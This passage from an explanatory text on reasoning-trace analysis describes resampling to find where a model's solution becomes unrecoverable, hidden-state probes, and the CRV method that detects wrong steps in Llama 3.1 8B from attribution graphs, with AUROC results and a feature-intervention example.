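Vₜ* = the largest of Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, … up to the end of the trace.

The trace is lost at the first step where Vₜ* is 0.1 or less. Suppose eight continuations from each of six cuts give these results:

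| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vₜ* | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The model can no longer succeed from step 8 on. The zero at step 4 doesn't mark this point, because the model could still succeed from a later step.

Under this definition, a wrong trace is either hopeless from the start, lost partway, or still able to succeed at every cut. Subhnil and colleagues applied the definition to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics problems. More than half of the wrong traces were hopeless from the start. Asking which step ruined these solutions makes little sense, because the model hardly ever solved the problem from any point. Among traces lost partway, the median loss came 70% of the way through for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. The chance of success was usually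 already low by then, so the last step was often the end of a gradual decline.

Resampling measures how often a particular model still reaches the correct answer from a given step. The step after which the model is unlikely to succeed may not be the one with the first error. A model may write a false equation and later correct it. It may also choose a valid but unhelpful approach and never reach the answer, even though no step is false.

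Still, an error in the written steps often makes the model less likely to reach the right answer. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models reached the right answer two to four times as often when they restarted from before the first error as when they restarted with the error still in place. As with deleting failed branches, part of the gain may come from having less of a bad attempt to build on.

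Subhnil and colleagues also tried to find the lost step without resampling, by training probes on the models' hidden states. No single probe beat a rule that always guesses a fixed fraction of the way through the trace. For the smaller model, a probe trained for this task failed to beat the rule in all ten runs. The result may partly reflect noisy labels, which came from only 4 to 16 continuations per cut. Also, for about half of the traces, the hidden state stored for the final step came from an earlier step. A search that checked widely spaced positions and then narrowed the interval came within two steps of the labelled position 80.4% of the time, using 6.6 cuts per trace. But the search used the same continuations that defined the labels, so this result measures efficiency more than accuracy.

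### Looking inside the computation of a step

An attribution graph records influences among a model's internal features while it computes something. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used such graphs to detect wrong steps. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), has four stages:

1. **Make the model easier to interpret.** Part of each layer is a dense network whose individual numbers are hard to interpret. Zhao and colleagues replace it with a transcoder, a network trained to give nearly the same output using a small number of active features. Some features have a recognisable meaning, such as multiplication.
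2. **Build an attribution graph for each step.** Its nodes are input tokens, active features and possible output tokens. The program works backward from the output and keeps the strongest influences.
3. **Summarise the graph in numbers.** These include how many features are active, how strongly they influence the output, which layers they are in and how densely they are connected.
4. **Train a classifier.** It learns from labelled steps to predict from these numbers whether a step is correct.

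They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with three tasks: evaluating true-or-false expressions, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving GSM8K problems. A program labelled the steps in the first two tasks, and a larger Llama model labelled the GSM8K steps, with people reviewing many of them. The baselines used the model's output probabilities or hidden states. These are the AUROC scores, in per cent:

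| Task | Best baseline | CRV trained on the same task | CRV trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 58.8 | 75.9 | 65.2 |
| Arithmetic expressions | 76.5 | 92.5 | 90.5 |
| GSM8K | 62.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

The internal graphs contain information about errors, but the classifier isn't accurate enough to rely on. If set to catch 95% of wrong steps, it would also flag 37% of correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. Zhao and colleagues didn't compare it with a model judge or a process reward model, so the results don't show that inspecting the model's internals finds errors better than reading its text. Plain arithmetic can be checked more accurately with a calculator than with either method.

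The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. When trained on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, its AUROC was 57.0, below the best baseline. In the other direction, it was 55.1. Between GSM8K and the true-or-false expressions, it was below 50 both ways, worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors look different inside the model in different tasks. Training on all three tasks largely solved the transfer problem for arithmetic and GSM8K, but a developer would still need labelled examples of each kind of error.

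The shape of the graph contributed least to the predictions. In arithmetic, leaving out the measures of connections lowered the AUROC from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out the strength and influence of the features lowered it to 88.3. In graphs of the written steps, the labels on the arrows similarly helped Banfi and colleagues' predictor more than the connections did.

### Changing a feature to correct a step

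In one example from the study, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly found 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 × 14 = 98, when it should have added 7 to the 14 first. The equation is true, so an equation checker would accept it. CRV flagged the step, and the step's graph contained an unusually active feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. Zhao and colleagues intervened by setting this feature to zero and letting the model write the step again. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

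A written graph could show that the model used the wrong operation to get 98, but it couldn't identify anything in the model to change. The intervention is evidence that the multiplication feature helped produce this mistake. The evidence is limited to this case and another where strengthening a feature corrected an error. Switching off the multiplication feature would naturally make a model more likely to add, so the intervention doesn't explain why the feature became active too early. Zhao and colleagues describe the intervention as a proof of concept.

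An attribution graph of this kind covers the computation of one step, whereas a dependency graph covers the whole argument. A dependency graph could be used to find a suspicious step, and an attribution graph to examine what drove it. Nobody in these studies tried this on a long trace. Zhao and colleagues avoided reasoning models because backtracking would complicate the analysis, and they consider CRV too computationally intensive for routine checking.

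Internal graphs also require the model's weights, a trained transcoder for each layer and a record of the computation behind each step, so they can't be built from a published solution alone. Because the transcoders only approximate the parts of the model they replace, the graph describes a slightly different model from the one people use.

Limited access also restricts work on written traces. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read every token it writes, so the full traces of DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, GPT-oss-120B and the Qwen3 models are available. With a closed model, the company decides how much of the trace to show. If it provides only a summary, the graph represents that summary, which may omit the failed attempts and corrections needed to locate errors.
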